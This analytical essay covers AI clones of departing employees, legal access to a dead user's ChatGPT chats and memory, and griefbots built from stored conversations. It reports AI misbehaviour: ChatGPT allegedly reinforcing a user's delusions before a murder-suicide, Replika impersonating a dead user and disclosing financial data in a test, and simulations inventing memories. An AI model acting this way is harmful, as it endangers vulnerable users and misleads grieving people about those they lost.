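The user names the colleague and supplies chat logs, emails, documents or screenshots. The program can collect some of these itself from Slack and its Chinese equivalents. A language model then extracts two tracks from the material. The capability track covers the person's responsibilities, standards and rules of thumb at work. An engineer's might include checking authentication and input validation before smaller problems. The behaviour track covers how the person communicates, including how they push back. The program writes each track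 to its own file, so an employer can run the capability track alone, and combines the two in a third file.

Users correct the package in ordinary language, for example by typing "he would not say that". If the correction concerns work, the program rewrites the relevant section. If it concerns behaviour, the program stores a record in the form

{scene, wrong, correct}

In a package based on Maya, the scene might be a client asking for a discount. The wrong response would be to agree at once, and the correct one would be to ask about volumes first. The program archives the current version before each change so that users can go back to it, but an archived version can also keep a private detail that someone has since removed.

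The colleagues who stayed make these corrections. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can build in the editor's bias and make disputed points look settled. A manager who found Maya too cautious with discounts could gradually make the assistant's version of her more generous.

Zhou and colleagues' evidence is about the project's popularity. By late May 2026 it had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and its gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. They acknowledge that they did not test whether a skill behaves like the person or improves anyone's work. They propose comparing the full package with each track on its own. That experiment would be useful in this dispute, because if the capability track alone worked as well as the full package, an employer would have little reason to copy a departing employee's manner.

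Within days, Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. It takes the document an employee has to hand over, replaces the useful parts with platitudes, and saves the original privately. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026), a China Daily article, tried the tool on advice to open a feature by placing a character in a specific scene. The tool changed this to say that an opening "can take different forms". Another program, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers hand over standard procedures while withholding their judgement.

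These tools protect the worker's bargaining position but leave whoever later relies on the document worse off. An employee who passes off a handover with little useful content as a real one may also be breaking her contract. Still, employers should expect workers to use these tools. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research in which workers withhold what they know once they expect it to be used against them.

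### What firms have built

Most reports of a cloned employee are about one gaming and media company in Shandong province. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) credits the story to the newspaper Dahe Daily, and The Jerusalem Post credits Securities Times. The company trained an agent on the chat logs and documents of a human resources specialist who had resigned. The agent answered routine questions, drafted interview invitations and made spreadsheets. A colleague called it "a bit dumb". The reports differ on whether the specialist was a man or a woman, but they all say the specialist had consented.

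Workers' Daily's *My Work Experience Was Developed Into a Skill Package* describes an agent that introduced itself to staff as the digital avatar of a former employee. It also describes a Beijing internet company that required everyone in its core departments to feed their work to agents that could imitate them. Those employees still worked there, and they seem to have had little choice.

The Caixin cover story *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, by Luo, Tang and Han, describes a worse case. Li Yao, a pseudonym, was a video editor who had recorded voice-overs. Nearly a year after she resigned, former colleagues told her that the company was still using her voice in advertisements. It had cloned her voice without her consent. She now spends her evenings scrolling through short videos to find the advertisements and report them.

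These cases show that companies have tried to replace departing employees with agents, but not that the agents do the work well. Ekelhart and colleagues discuss a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers that offers better evidence that expertise can be captured. An assistant trained on the conversations of the most successful workers raised productivity by 15% on average, and novices gained the most. The assistant drew on many people's conversations and did not imitate any one person.

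### Three gaps in the law

Employers have a reasonable claim to what their staff produce. They paid for the work, they owe clients continuity, and departing staff have always written handover notes. Workers reply that a salary doesn't buy the judgement they built over a career, their way of speaking, or what they told an assistant about their families. Qian and Yu (2026) argue in *When workers become 'skills'* that existing rules leave three gaps: over ownership, over use and benefit, and over responsibility.

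They argue that neither privacy law, which covers personal data, nor intellectual property law, which covers authored works, clearly settles who owns tacit knowledge. Employment law settles part of this question. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), England's Court of Appeal allowed a former sales manager to use what he remembered about his old employer's customers and prices, though he could not have copied a customer list to take with him. Maya can therefore take her negotiating sense to a rival, but the ruling doesn't prevent her old employer from keeping a written version of it.

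Privacy law also covers more than Qian and Yu suggest. A file that describes how Maya negotiates is personal data about her, so in Europe she could ask to see it and object to its use. If the company blends her habits with those of twenty colleagues and removes the names, she loses most of that protection, so the ownership gap is much wider for a skill pooled from a team than for a clone of one person.

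Their second gap concerns who controls the skill and who profits from it. Qian and Yu write that former employees often can't refuse, and cite reporting on Chinese firms that trained agents on former staff, but they don't mention that the Shandong employee agreed. Agreement is weak evidence of free consent anyway when the person asking controls your reference. European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely, so a company would probably rely on its legitimate interests instead, and Maya could object. China's privacy law lets employers use staff data without consent when human resources management requires it. Luo and colleagues report an intense debate over whether a clone of a former employee meets that standard.

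The law offers employees less help with money. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes the case of Wei, a graphic designer whose employer dismissed him after AI took over his work. A court in Guangzhou ordered the company to pay him 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of his severance. The ruling protected him against unfair dismissal but gave him no share of the income from the AI, and it would not help Maya, who resigned.

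Wang Tianyu, a labour law scholar quoted by Luo and colleagues, wants "data dividends" that would pay workers for the value of their extracted skills. These would be hard to calculate, because once a company has trained a model on many people's work, nobody can say with much confidence how much any one of them contributed. A salary also covers some teaching of colleagues already. Collective bargaining looks more practical. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated consent and payment for digital replicas. An agreement on office workers' clones could follow the same pattern, with a separate fee that a worker can turn down without losing her job or her reference.

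The third gap, responsibility, mostly concerns the worker's name. If an agent quotes a client the wrong price, the client can hold the company responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But if the agent calls itself Maya, the client may also blame Maya, who now works elsewhere and can't correct the mistake. The GDPR lets her demand that the company correct inaccurate data about her, but she first has to learn of the mistake. The company could avoid this by removing her name and manner from the agent.

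All these rights are hard to use without proof. The lawyer Yu Zehui told Luo and colleagues that companies rarely admit they trained a model on a particular person's data. A former employee can no longer log in to check.

### Who should sort Maya's account, and when

Because Maya merged her workspaces, all six entries are now in her employer's account. They should divide like this:

| Entry | Should the employer keep it? | Should Maya get a copy? |
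|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | No | Yes |
| Her mother's diagnosis | No | Yes, if she still needs help with it |
| Client's price list | Yes, in the client's file | No |
| Joint mortgage | No | Yes |
| Unhappy in her marriage | No | Only if she asks |
| Prefers short answers | No, it has no use for it | Yes |

The employer should not be the first to sort the memory, because it would have to read the private entries to find them. Maya should not sort it alone either, because she might label a client's prices as personal and take them to a competitor, or delete evidence of her own misconduct.

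Ekelhart and colleagues argue that the system has to do most of the work when it writes each entry, by recording where the information came from and how confidential it is. They also suggest splitting a work memory into a lesson and the case behind it. Suppose the assistant noted that one client accepts a higher price if Maya offers faster delivery. Maya could take the lesson that some buyers will pay for speed, while the client's name and the price would stay with the employer. Nobody has yet shown that a system can make this split reliably, so a person would have to check anything she takes.

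When Maya gives notice, the company should show her the list while she can still sign in. She marks what is private, and the company checks only what she wants to take or delete. A reviewer outside her management line, or an outside lawyer, settles disputes without passing the private entries to her boss. Reviewing saved memories needn't take long, since the 80 people in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 26 each. Two years of chats would take far longer, which is a good reason to label them from the start.

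A company that dismisses someone on the spot has to close her account, but it can still give her two weeks of access to a read-only page of her entries, with no way to search the company's files. If a lawsuit is likely, the reviewer should lock the disputed entries instead of deleting them.

The company also has to finish sorting the account before it builds anything from it. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that deleting logs after 90 days does little about a model the company tuned on them in the second week. If the employer had turned Maya's chats into a skill while she still worked there, deleting the diagnosis on her last day would not remove any part of it already built into the skill.

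Most of this would be unnecessary if she had kept two accounts. OpenAI advises people to use a personal account for anything unrelated to work, but a personal account opened with a work email address can later come under the employer's control if the company claims its domain. The merge screen should therefore display a warning, before she accepts, that she will lose her old chats when she leaves the job, and it should let her choose which chats to move.

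## A user dies and the family asks for the chats

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT in the months before, and had posted some of the conversations on social media. In the posted conversations, according to the lawsuits that followed, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that people close to him were plotting against him. His family wanted the conversations he had not posted.

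Adams's estate alleges that Soelberg's estate asked OpenAI for the full logs and that OpenAI refused, citing a separate confidentiality agreement. The lawyers for Adams's estate reply that users own their chats under OpenAI's terms, so Soelberg's chats passed to his estate when he died. But owning the chats may not oblige OpenAI to hand over its copy, just as a letter writer's heirs can own the copyright in her letters while someone else keeps the paper.

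### Two estates, two lawsuits

First County Bank sued OpenAI as Adams's executor, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. The suit also names Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner (Fortune, 2025). Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, filed a separate suit 18 days later. The other details in the table come from Daily Journal (2026); Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents Soelberg's estate; and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

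| | Adams's estate | Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 11 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court | Federal court in San Francisco |
| Main question | Did ChatGPT contribute to her killing? | Did ChatGPT contribute to his suicide? |
| What it wants | Damages and an order for better safeguards | Damages |
| Late 2026 | In a group of 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman | Active, before Judge William Orrick |

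Both estates accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT dangerously and failing to warn people, but they have different claims to the chats. Soelberg's estate acts for the user. Adams never used ChatGPT, according to her estate, so she left no account. Her executor wants the logs as evidence of what ChatGPT told her son about her.

The estates may also need different conversations. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because it largely overlapped with the state case. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* records that Soelberg's estate argued in March 2026 that the two were distinct. Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue in April. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that a product that encourages delusions leading to self-harm may not encourage harm to other people, and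 that OpenAI may have known about one risk and not the other. A court could therefore give each estate the chats that are relevant to its own claim.

Progress in the state case has been slow. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined 12 suits over ChatGPT in February, over First County Bank's objection. The order paused all of them until a trial judge took over, and until then nobody could file a motion to compel the other side to produce evidence. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The families and OpenAI still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make it subject to the stricter rules of product liability, or a service, as OpenAI maintains. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes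 the litigation as continuing on 1 December 2026.

No public report seems to show that OpenAI has given either estate the full logs. It will probably have to hand over at least the relevant ones, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from the other. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a living user's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who said he was stalking her, with a deadline about a week after she sued (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). But a family that must sue to read the chats has to decide whether to sue without knowing what is in them.

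### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their complaint that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". OpenAI answered in November that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It also said that his parents had quoted the chats selectively and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. The company said it had filed the transcripts with the court under seal.

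OpenAI relied on the full chat history of the Raines' son when it thought the history would help its defence, but allegedly withheld Soelberg's from his estate, which wanted to know what had happened. OpenAI can defend treating the cases differently. The Raines already had their son's chats, and sealing the transcripts kept them from the public, while Soelberg's estate had not seen the conversations it asked for and had not yet filed a lawsuit. Still, a company accused of contributing to a death shouldn't control when the full record comes out. If it uses a dead user's chats in its own defence, families in similar cases should get the same access under the same seal.

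The information ChatGPT stored about these users may matter as much as what they typed. In their petition to San Francisco Superior Court, lawyers for several other families listed "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" among the features they say made users dependent. Hagens Berman similarly alleges that ChatGPT built on earlier conversations with Soelberg in ways that reinforced his delusions. To test such claims, a court would need the saved memories and the memory summary as they stood when the user died.

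The summary might still change after the user dies, because ChatGPT's background process keeps rewriting it. If Maya died in June with a flight to Singapore booked for July, the process might rewrite her summary in August to say that she had taken the trip. As soon as a provider learns of a death, it should stop any process that rewrites the memory.

### American law permits disclosure more often than it requires it

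The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. One exception allows disclosure with the "lawful consent" of the sender or a recipient, or of the subscriber to a storage service. Congress did not specify who can consent for someone who has died.

The highest court in Massachusetts answered that question in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017). John Ajemian died in 2006 without a will. His brother and sister, who were the personal representatives of his estate, asked Yahoo for his emails. Yahoo refused, arguing that the Act prohibited it from sharing them. The court held that personal representatives can give lawful consent on a dead user's behalf. It reasoned that if only the user could consent, the Act would take part of the job of managing estates away from the states, and it found no clear sign that Congress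 intended this.

The ruling didn't give the Ajemians the emails. Under the Act, a company that has consent "may" disclose messages but doesn't have to. Yahoo also argued that its terms of service let it refuse, and the court sent that issue back to a lower court. *Ajemian* would therefore help Soelberg's estate more against an argument based on the Act than against one based on a confidentiality agreement.

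Most states have since adopted some version of a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act of 2015. Connecticut, where Soelberg lived, is one of them. The model act ranks the places where a user might have left instructions:

1. An online tool from the provider, separate from its terms of service, in which the user says who may see the data.
2. A will or similar document, if the user hasn't used such a tool.
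3. The provider's terms of service, if the user has left no instructions at all.

If none of these covers the question, the act normally lets the representative get a list of whom the user wrote to and when, along with other digital records. To read the messages, the representative needs the user's consent or a court order. The provider can insist that a court first find the disclosure reasonably necessary for administering the estate.

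That gives OpenAI a better answer to Soelberg's estate than the one it allegedly gave. If he left no instructions, OpenAI could have asked for a court order, and a judge, rather than the company, would then have decided. Tracing debts would meet the standard, and investigating a claim that belongs to the estate might, but wanting to understand why a son died probably would not.

The act also excludes an employer's digital assets that an employee uses for work. If Maya had merged her personal chats into her company's workspace, as in the previous case, Tom might have to ask her employer for them.

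### Is a memory summary a communication?

These laws were written for email, where one person writes to another. In a chat with an assistant, the other party is software that the provider runs. Courts have not settled whether OpenAI is the recipient of Maya's messages or a service that stores and processes them for her. If it is the recipient, it could arguably consent to disclosure itself. The Act's rule for storage and processing services applies only if the provider is not authorised to use the contents for other purposes, and OpenAI may train models on chats if the user allows it.

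A memory summary is harder to classify because nobody sent it to anyone. It's closer to a note that a secretary keeps about her employer, and on that view the entry about Maya's marriage isn't a communication. The opposing argument relies on the Act's definition of contents, which covers "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A sentence the system wrote from Maya's complaints about Tom reveals the substance of those complaints, even if it repeats none of her words.

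If the summary did not count as a communication under the model act, Tom, as Maya's representative, would need a court order to read her chats but could normally get the summary by asking for it. The summary is shorter and more revealing than most of the chats, and it may be wrong. Courts should avoid this result by giving every derived item at least as much protection as the most private message it came from. A provider could apply that rule automatically if it had provenance records, but otherwise it would have to treat the whole summary as private.

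### The German Facebook ruling

German law starts from inheritance instead of the secrecy of messages. In 2012 a 15-year-old girl died in Berlin, and her parents hoped to learn from her private Facebook messages whether her death was an accident or suicide. They had her password, but Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page, which stopped anyone from logging in. The parents sued for access. They won in 2015, lost on appeal in 2017, and finally won in the Federal Court of Justice on 12 July 2018.

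The court held that the girl's contract with Facebook passed to her parents as her heirs, along with the right to see everything in the account. Facebook could not use its memorial rules to take that right away. Heirs inherit private letters and diaries, and the court saw no reason to treat digital ones differently. It accepted that Facebook users expect some discretion, but reasoned that a person sends a message to an account and can't be sure who will read it there, even while the owner is alive. The secrecy of telecommunications didn't protect the messages from the heirs, because they had taken the girl's place and were no longer outsiders. European data protection law didn't protect the messages from them either, because it doesn't cover the dead and the parents' interests outweighed those of her friends.

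Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick with a PDF of about 14,000 pages. In 2020 the same court ruled that this was not enough. The parents were entitled to look around the account as their daughter could have done, though not to post from it.

If a German court took the same view of ChatGPT, Maya's heirs could read her chats and her memory page. The comparison with letters works well for Maya's own words but less well for what she said about other people. The girl's friends chose to write to her account and accepted some risk that others would read their messages, but Maya's mother sent nothing to ChatGPT and did not choose to have her diagnosis stored there.

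Maya's heirs might also see less than she could have demanded while alive. They inherit her contract, but her right of access under the GDPR ends with her death unless national law continues it. That right covers conclusions about her that the memory page doesn't show.

### National rules in Europe

The GDPR does not cover the personal data of dead people and lets each country make its own rules for it (Recital 27). France and Spain chose almost opposite defaults.

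In France, people can leave instructions about keeping, deleting or passing on their data after death, and a company's terms cannot override them. If someone leaves none, the heirs can obtain data they need to settle the estate and can have the accounts closed. If Tom were in France, he could ask for information about the mortgage but would have trouble getting the rest of Maya's chats this way.

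In Spain, relatives and heirs can ask a company for access to a dead person's data unless that person expressly prohibited it. Even if the person did, heirs can get data about the person's property. If Tom lived in Spain, he could ask for everything, though other people's rights might limit what he received.

Both countries still protect living people who appear in the records. The GDPR applies in full to Maya's mother, so a provider would need a legal basis to send her diagnosis to Tom, whatever Maya had wanted.

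### Naming someone in advance

A legacy contact is someone a user names to receive or manage their account after they die. Apple, Google and Facebook have offered versions of this for years. ChatGPT's trusted contact, introduced in 2026, has a different purpose, though it may sound similar.

| Tool | What triggers it | What the chosen person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Legacy Contact | A death certificate and an access key | Photos, messages, notes and files, but not stored passwords |
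| Google Inactive Account Manager | Three to 18 months without activity | The kinds of data the user chose |
| Facebook legacy contact | Facebook learns of the death | Control of the memorial page, but no private messages |
| ChatGPT trusted contact | Signs of serious suicide risk while the user is alive | A short alert, with no chats |

Apple lets users name up to five contacts, who get three years of access before it deletes the account. Google allows up to ten, and users can choose what each one receives or have Google delete the whole account. Facebook lets people choose deletion instead of a memorial page. Of the three, Google's tool gives users the most control over different kinds of data. Its main drawback is that it takes effect only after a period of inactivity, even if the family has a death certificate.

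According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult with a personal account can name one trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's monitoring finds signs of a serious suicide risk and trained reviewers agree, OpenAI tells the contact that the subject came up and suggests checking in, but shares no chat details or transcripts. The contact has no right to see anything after the user dies. Under the model act, naming a trusted contact wouldn't count as using an online tool, because the user gives no instructions about disclosure.

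OpenAI should not simply turn trusted contacts into legacy contacts. A user may choose a friend as a trusted contact because he answers the phone at night, but not want him to read two years of conversations, many of which may be about him.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to let users decide what happens to an assistant's memory after their death. Google users can have Gemini's records deleted with the rest of their account, but Google doesn't appear to offer a separate choice about what Gemini remembers. If a user arranged for Google to share their records after its longest waiting period, 18 months, almost no Gemini activity would be left to share, because Google deletes it after 18 months by default.

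A dead user's ChatGPT account may stay open. If OpenAI decides to close it for inactivity, it will send the warning to the user's own inbox. A paid subscription may continue for as long as the card works. If relatives can unlock the phone, they can probably open the app and read everything, as the Raines did, whatever the provider's policy on requests. A formal policy mostly affects families who are locked out, but it also gives families who have access a reason to come forward instead of pretending to be the user.

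### What the living need and what the dead confided

Families ask for chats for several reasons, and they don't all need the same chats. Some need evidence. Without Adam Raine's conversations, his parents might never have known that ChatGPT was involved, and only OpenAI could have told them. Others need to settle practical affairs. If the user consulted an assistant about money for two years, those chats may contain the only hint that a pension or a private loan exists.

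American law recognises grief less than the other reasons a family might have for requesting the chats. Charbel Habib, one of the parents suing OpenAI, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, Lebanese investigators began examining the boy's devices, and the family said they then had no information for three months. The German parents waited more than five years for a final ruling. Both families wanted to know what had happened to their child, and the chats were the most likely place to find out. A parent's claim is also stronger when the child was a minor, since parents would normally have had some say over the account. Reading the chats can also be painful, and there seems to be little research on whether it helps people grieve.

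The confidences of the person who died weigh against sharing the chats, even if the dead cannot feel embarrassed and have no further use for privacy. Maya is alive when she decides what to type, and she may type less if she expects Tom to read it one day. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), when it held that a lawyer's duty of confidentiality to a client generally survives the client's death. Prosecutors wanted notes of a conversation between the White House lawyer Vincent Foster and his own attorney shortly before Foster died. The court thought people would speak less frankly to lawyers if they knew the conversation could be disclosed after their death, and might worry about their reputations, civil liability or harm to friends and family.

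Chats with an assistant have no such legal protection, but the worry about candour applies to them too. Someone who would not tell a relative about a drinking problem may ask ChatGPT about it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the prospect of relatives reading the chats would make people less open. The *Swidler* rule also has a useful exception for disputes between heirs over what a dead person wanted done with her property. Courts can then admit what she told her lawyer, on the theory that she would have wanted her wishes carried out. Maya might well want her family to see her chats about the mortgage but not the ones about her marriage.

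People named in the chats have a separate claim, which Maya's death doesn't weaken. They can have the most to lose or gain from disclosure. Maya's mother may have told only Maya about the diagnosis. Suzanne Adams had no say over what her son told ChatGPT about her, but her executor now needs those passages.

### Three defaults for Maya's memory

Suppose Maya dies without leaving instructions. She is still married to Tom, who becomes her personal representative and asks for everything. The provider could delete the memory, give him all of it, or give him only what he needs. The table assumes she used a personal account.

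| Entry | Deletion by default | Access by default | Limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Gone, along with possible evidence | Tom gets it | Locked unless her treatment is in question |
| Her mother's diagnosis | Gone | Tom learns it, even if her mother kept it from him | Withheld from Tom |
| Client's price list | Gone, though her employer should have a copy | Tom gets a client's confidential prices | Withheld from Tom |
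| Joint mortgage | Gone, though the lender has records | Tom gets it | Tom gets it |
| Unhappy in her marriage | Gone | Tom reads it and can't ask her about it | Withheld from Tom |
| Prefers short answers | Gone | Tom gets it | Withheld, since nobody needs it |

Deleting everything protects Maya's confidences and her mother's, and many people might choose it for themselves. Tom would lose little, since the bank can tell him about the mortgage. But deletion can also destroy evidence. If Maya died after a hospital gave her penicillin, an old chat could be the best proof that she knew she was allergic and would have said so if asked. Automatic deletion would be worse still in a case like Soelberg's, because OpenAI would be destroying evidence about its own product before anyone had a chance to sue.

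Giving Tom everything would preserve the evidence, and families have long read the letters and diaries of the dead. But a diary contains what its author decided to write, and Maya didn't write the entry about her marriage. She could have burned a diary, whereas memories made from a chat can remain after she deletes the chat. Tom couldn't tell whether the entry reflected two years of unhappiness or one bad week, and he couldn't ask her. If relatives or lawyers are deciding whether he was a good husband, they might also give the system's guess far more weight than it deserves.

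An heir like Tom may also have reasons to use the records selectively. If Adams's estate sued Soelberg's over the killing, the administrator of Soelberg's estate would have an interest in finding and volunteering only the chats that support blaming ChatGPT. An heir who receives the only copy can also destroy it.

Limited access is the best default, although it takes the most work. Tom could deal with the mortgage without learning the diagnosis, and the record of the allergy would stay available in case somebody needed to prove it. Only a court with a good reason could see the entry about the marriage.

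### How limited access could work

The provider should lock the account as soon as someone proves that the user has died. The assistant would stop answering from the memory, the background process would stop rewriting it, and nobody could use it to train a model or build a chatbot that imitates the user. If relatives are already reading the chats on an unlocked phone, they will lose access, so the provider has to explain how to request what they need.

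Tom would then ask for information for a specific purpose, such as finding debts, insurance policies and accounts. Software could search the chats for these, but the provider should send him the passages in Maya's own words rather than an answer written by the assistant, because a language model could invent a pension or report her question about a loan as a debt. A trained reviewer should first check each passage and remove anything about her mother or a client. This is slow and imperfect, and a stranger would read some of Maya's private messages. That's probably better than letting Tom read them all or having nobody read them, but the reviewer should see only what the search found.

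Parents who want to understand a child's death can't specify in advance which words they're looking for, so they need a different process. They should be able to ask a court, or an independent reviewer who can act faster, to read the chats from the last weeks or months and release those that bear on the death. If the child was under 18, the default should be to release these chats, except for other people's secrets. If the child was an adult, the reviewer should give more weight to signs of what they wanted, such as a deleted chat or a remark that the family must not find out.

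Anyone outside the user's estate, like Adams's executor, should have to go through a court. The judge can order the provider to preserve the whole record and give both sides the relevant parts under the same restrictions. That includes the saved memories and the summary, because their errors may be part of the case. In an ordinary estate, the provider should leave the system's conclusions about the user out of what it gives the representative, who doesn't need them.

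The lock also needs an end date. Families in California generally have two years to bring a wrongful death claim, so deleting the chats sooner could destroy evidence while they could still sue. Apple's three years would leave some room for people who learn of the chats late. The period should start when the provider learns of the death, and a lawsuit or a pending request should extend it. When the period ends, the provider should delete everything, including whatever it withheld from the user's family.

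Users should be able to replace any of these defaults. An assistant could ask in its settings, not mid-conversation, who may receive practical information, who may read the chats, and what the provider must delete. Under the model act, an answer given in such a tool would override a will, so the user must be able to change it at any time, and the provider should remind her of it every year or so. A user who named her husband as a recipient in her first week may feel differently by the time the assistant has inferred that she is unhappy in her marriage. The reminder shouldn't mention that inference, since her husband might see the notification.

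## Stored conversations are used to imitate someone who is gone

Relatives who can open a dead user's account can also ask the assistant to answer as the dead person. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou tested this with three ChatGPT accounts and three Replika accounts. They gave each account an invented user's details, including a name, an age, hobbies and a fake credit card number. A day later they told the assistant that the account belonged to a friend who had died, and asked it to comfort them by pretending to be the friend. ChatGPT declined, but Replika agreed and also disclosed personal and financial information. The test shows that the companies had chosen different defaults, but it used too few accounts to show how reliably either assistant keeps to them.

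A simulation of a person is a chatbot built from that person's records to answer as they would. If the person has died, researchers call the simulation a griefbot, deadbot or generative ghost.

### How people build a simulation

A simulation works like any assistant with a memory, except that the prompt also includes an instruction, I, about whom to play:

reply = f(θ, [I ∥ M ∥ q])

The stored material, M, can be messages the person sent. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) discusses an early bot that used the texts of Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. A developer can also train the model on the messages, which changes the weights, θ, instead of M. Training may copy the person's phrasing more closely, but it makes individual messages much harder to remove.

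Many simulations need no records, because people type in what they remember. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked to a simulation for at least a month. Seventeen of them used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love, and a man listed his friend's habitual phrases. Some cloned a voice from old recordings. Users also corrected the bot's mistakes, as when one woman told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

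### What an assistant's memory would add

If Maya died, her assistant would already have M. Tom would only have to sign in and write "Answer as Maya."

The imitation would draw on questions she had never asked a person and on conclusions about her that she had never seen. If it spoke in the first person, the system's stored guess that she was unhappy in her marriage could become "I was unhappy with you," and Tom would hear it as a confession from his wife.

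People who build a simulation from their own recollections can leave things out. One of Li and Lan's participants, S17, included her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses in her simulation, but left out what she considered family shame. If a simulation drew on everything in Maya's account, no one would have chosen what to leave out.

The same memory would be a poor guide to how Maya talked. She joked with Tom by text and asked the assistant about mortgage rates, so her family would recognise little of her in the memory, even though it would contain a lot that she kept private. The assistant's note that she prefers short answers describes what she liked to read, but a simulation that applied it to her own speech might make her sound curt.

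### Two studies of people who talked to their dead

The other main study of 2026, *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, University of Colorado Boulder), compared a simulation that spoke as the dead person with one that spoke about them in the third person.

| | Fudan University | University of Colorado Boulder |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 people in China | 16 people aged 22 to 50 |
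| Simulation | One they had set up or used themselves | Two versions that researchers made with GPT-4 from a short description |
| Time spent with it | One month to two years | About 20 minutes with each version |
| Evidence | Interviews of 40 minutes to an hour | Chat logs and interviews |

In the Boulder study, a researcher copied each message into ChatGPT, checked the reply and pasted it into a Zoom chat, so each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. Most participants felt closer to the first-person version, and one woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". But one participant preferred the third person because it "felt less like impersonating", and another thought it was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at people rather than with them. CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost* wrongly reports that the preference for the first person was unanimous.

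Several people began calling the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as someone speaking about their relative, so the distance created by the third person didn't last long. Nobody switched the other way, from treating it as their relative to treating it as a narrator.

Participants cared more about tone than facts. One man nearly stopped when the simulation of his stepfather called him "champ", although it had the stepfather's background right. All 16 participants said afterwards that they would use such a simulation again, according to CU Boulder, but almost all worried about how it would affect grieving relatives.

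Li and Lan's participants had used their simulations for much longer, and some described changes in what they remembered. One felt that talking to her simulated grandmother had strengthened vague memories. Another said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she didn't want him to become like that. When S17 showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph, the simulation replied that the day had been very windy and that S17 had been told to wear her scarf but had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. S17 didn't remember this and asked the interviewer whether she had forgotten it or the simulation had made it up.

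Li and Lan recruited participants on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, which would attract those who liked the technology. They also had no record of what participants remembered beforehand. The scarf story therefore shows that a simulation can leave someone unsure of her own past, but not how often that happens or whether the false detail lasts.

### Ward's argument about memory

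Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published a paper on this problem on 3 November 2026. Ward calls it mnemonic distortion. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes and explains the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. People partly rebuild a memory when they recall it, so later information can change it.
2. A simulation makes new claims about the dead person, even if the user only wants to feel close to them. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought. A photograph makes no new claims.
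3. The simulation delivers true, extrapolated and invented claims in the same voice. Details the user recognises make the unfamiliar ones more believable.
4. Mourners are badly placed to spot the inventions. People overestimate how accurate chatbots are and trust a source that responds more than one that doesn't, and grief can impair their judgement.
5. Some inventions therefore enter the user's memory, and her idea of the person comes partly from the machine.
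6. That is a harm, because it damages her knowledge of the person she wanted to remember.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Ward accepts that a sibling's version of events can also change what someone remembers, and claims only that simulations carry a distinctive risk because users did not write the new material and can't easily check it. Unlike the chatbot, a sibling may have been there on the windy day.

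The best evidence for the fifth step comes from experiments unrelated to grief. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one in which a chatbot slipped small falsehoods into conversations, and people formed more false memories and kept fewer correct ones. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports another, in which misleading AI summaries of a video cut eyewitness accuracy from 84% to 45%. But the researchers supplied these errors deliberately, and people misremember a video clip more easily than someone they knew well. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment with mourners.

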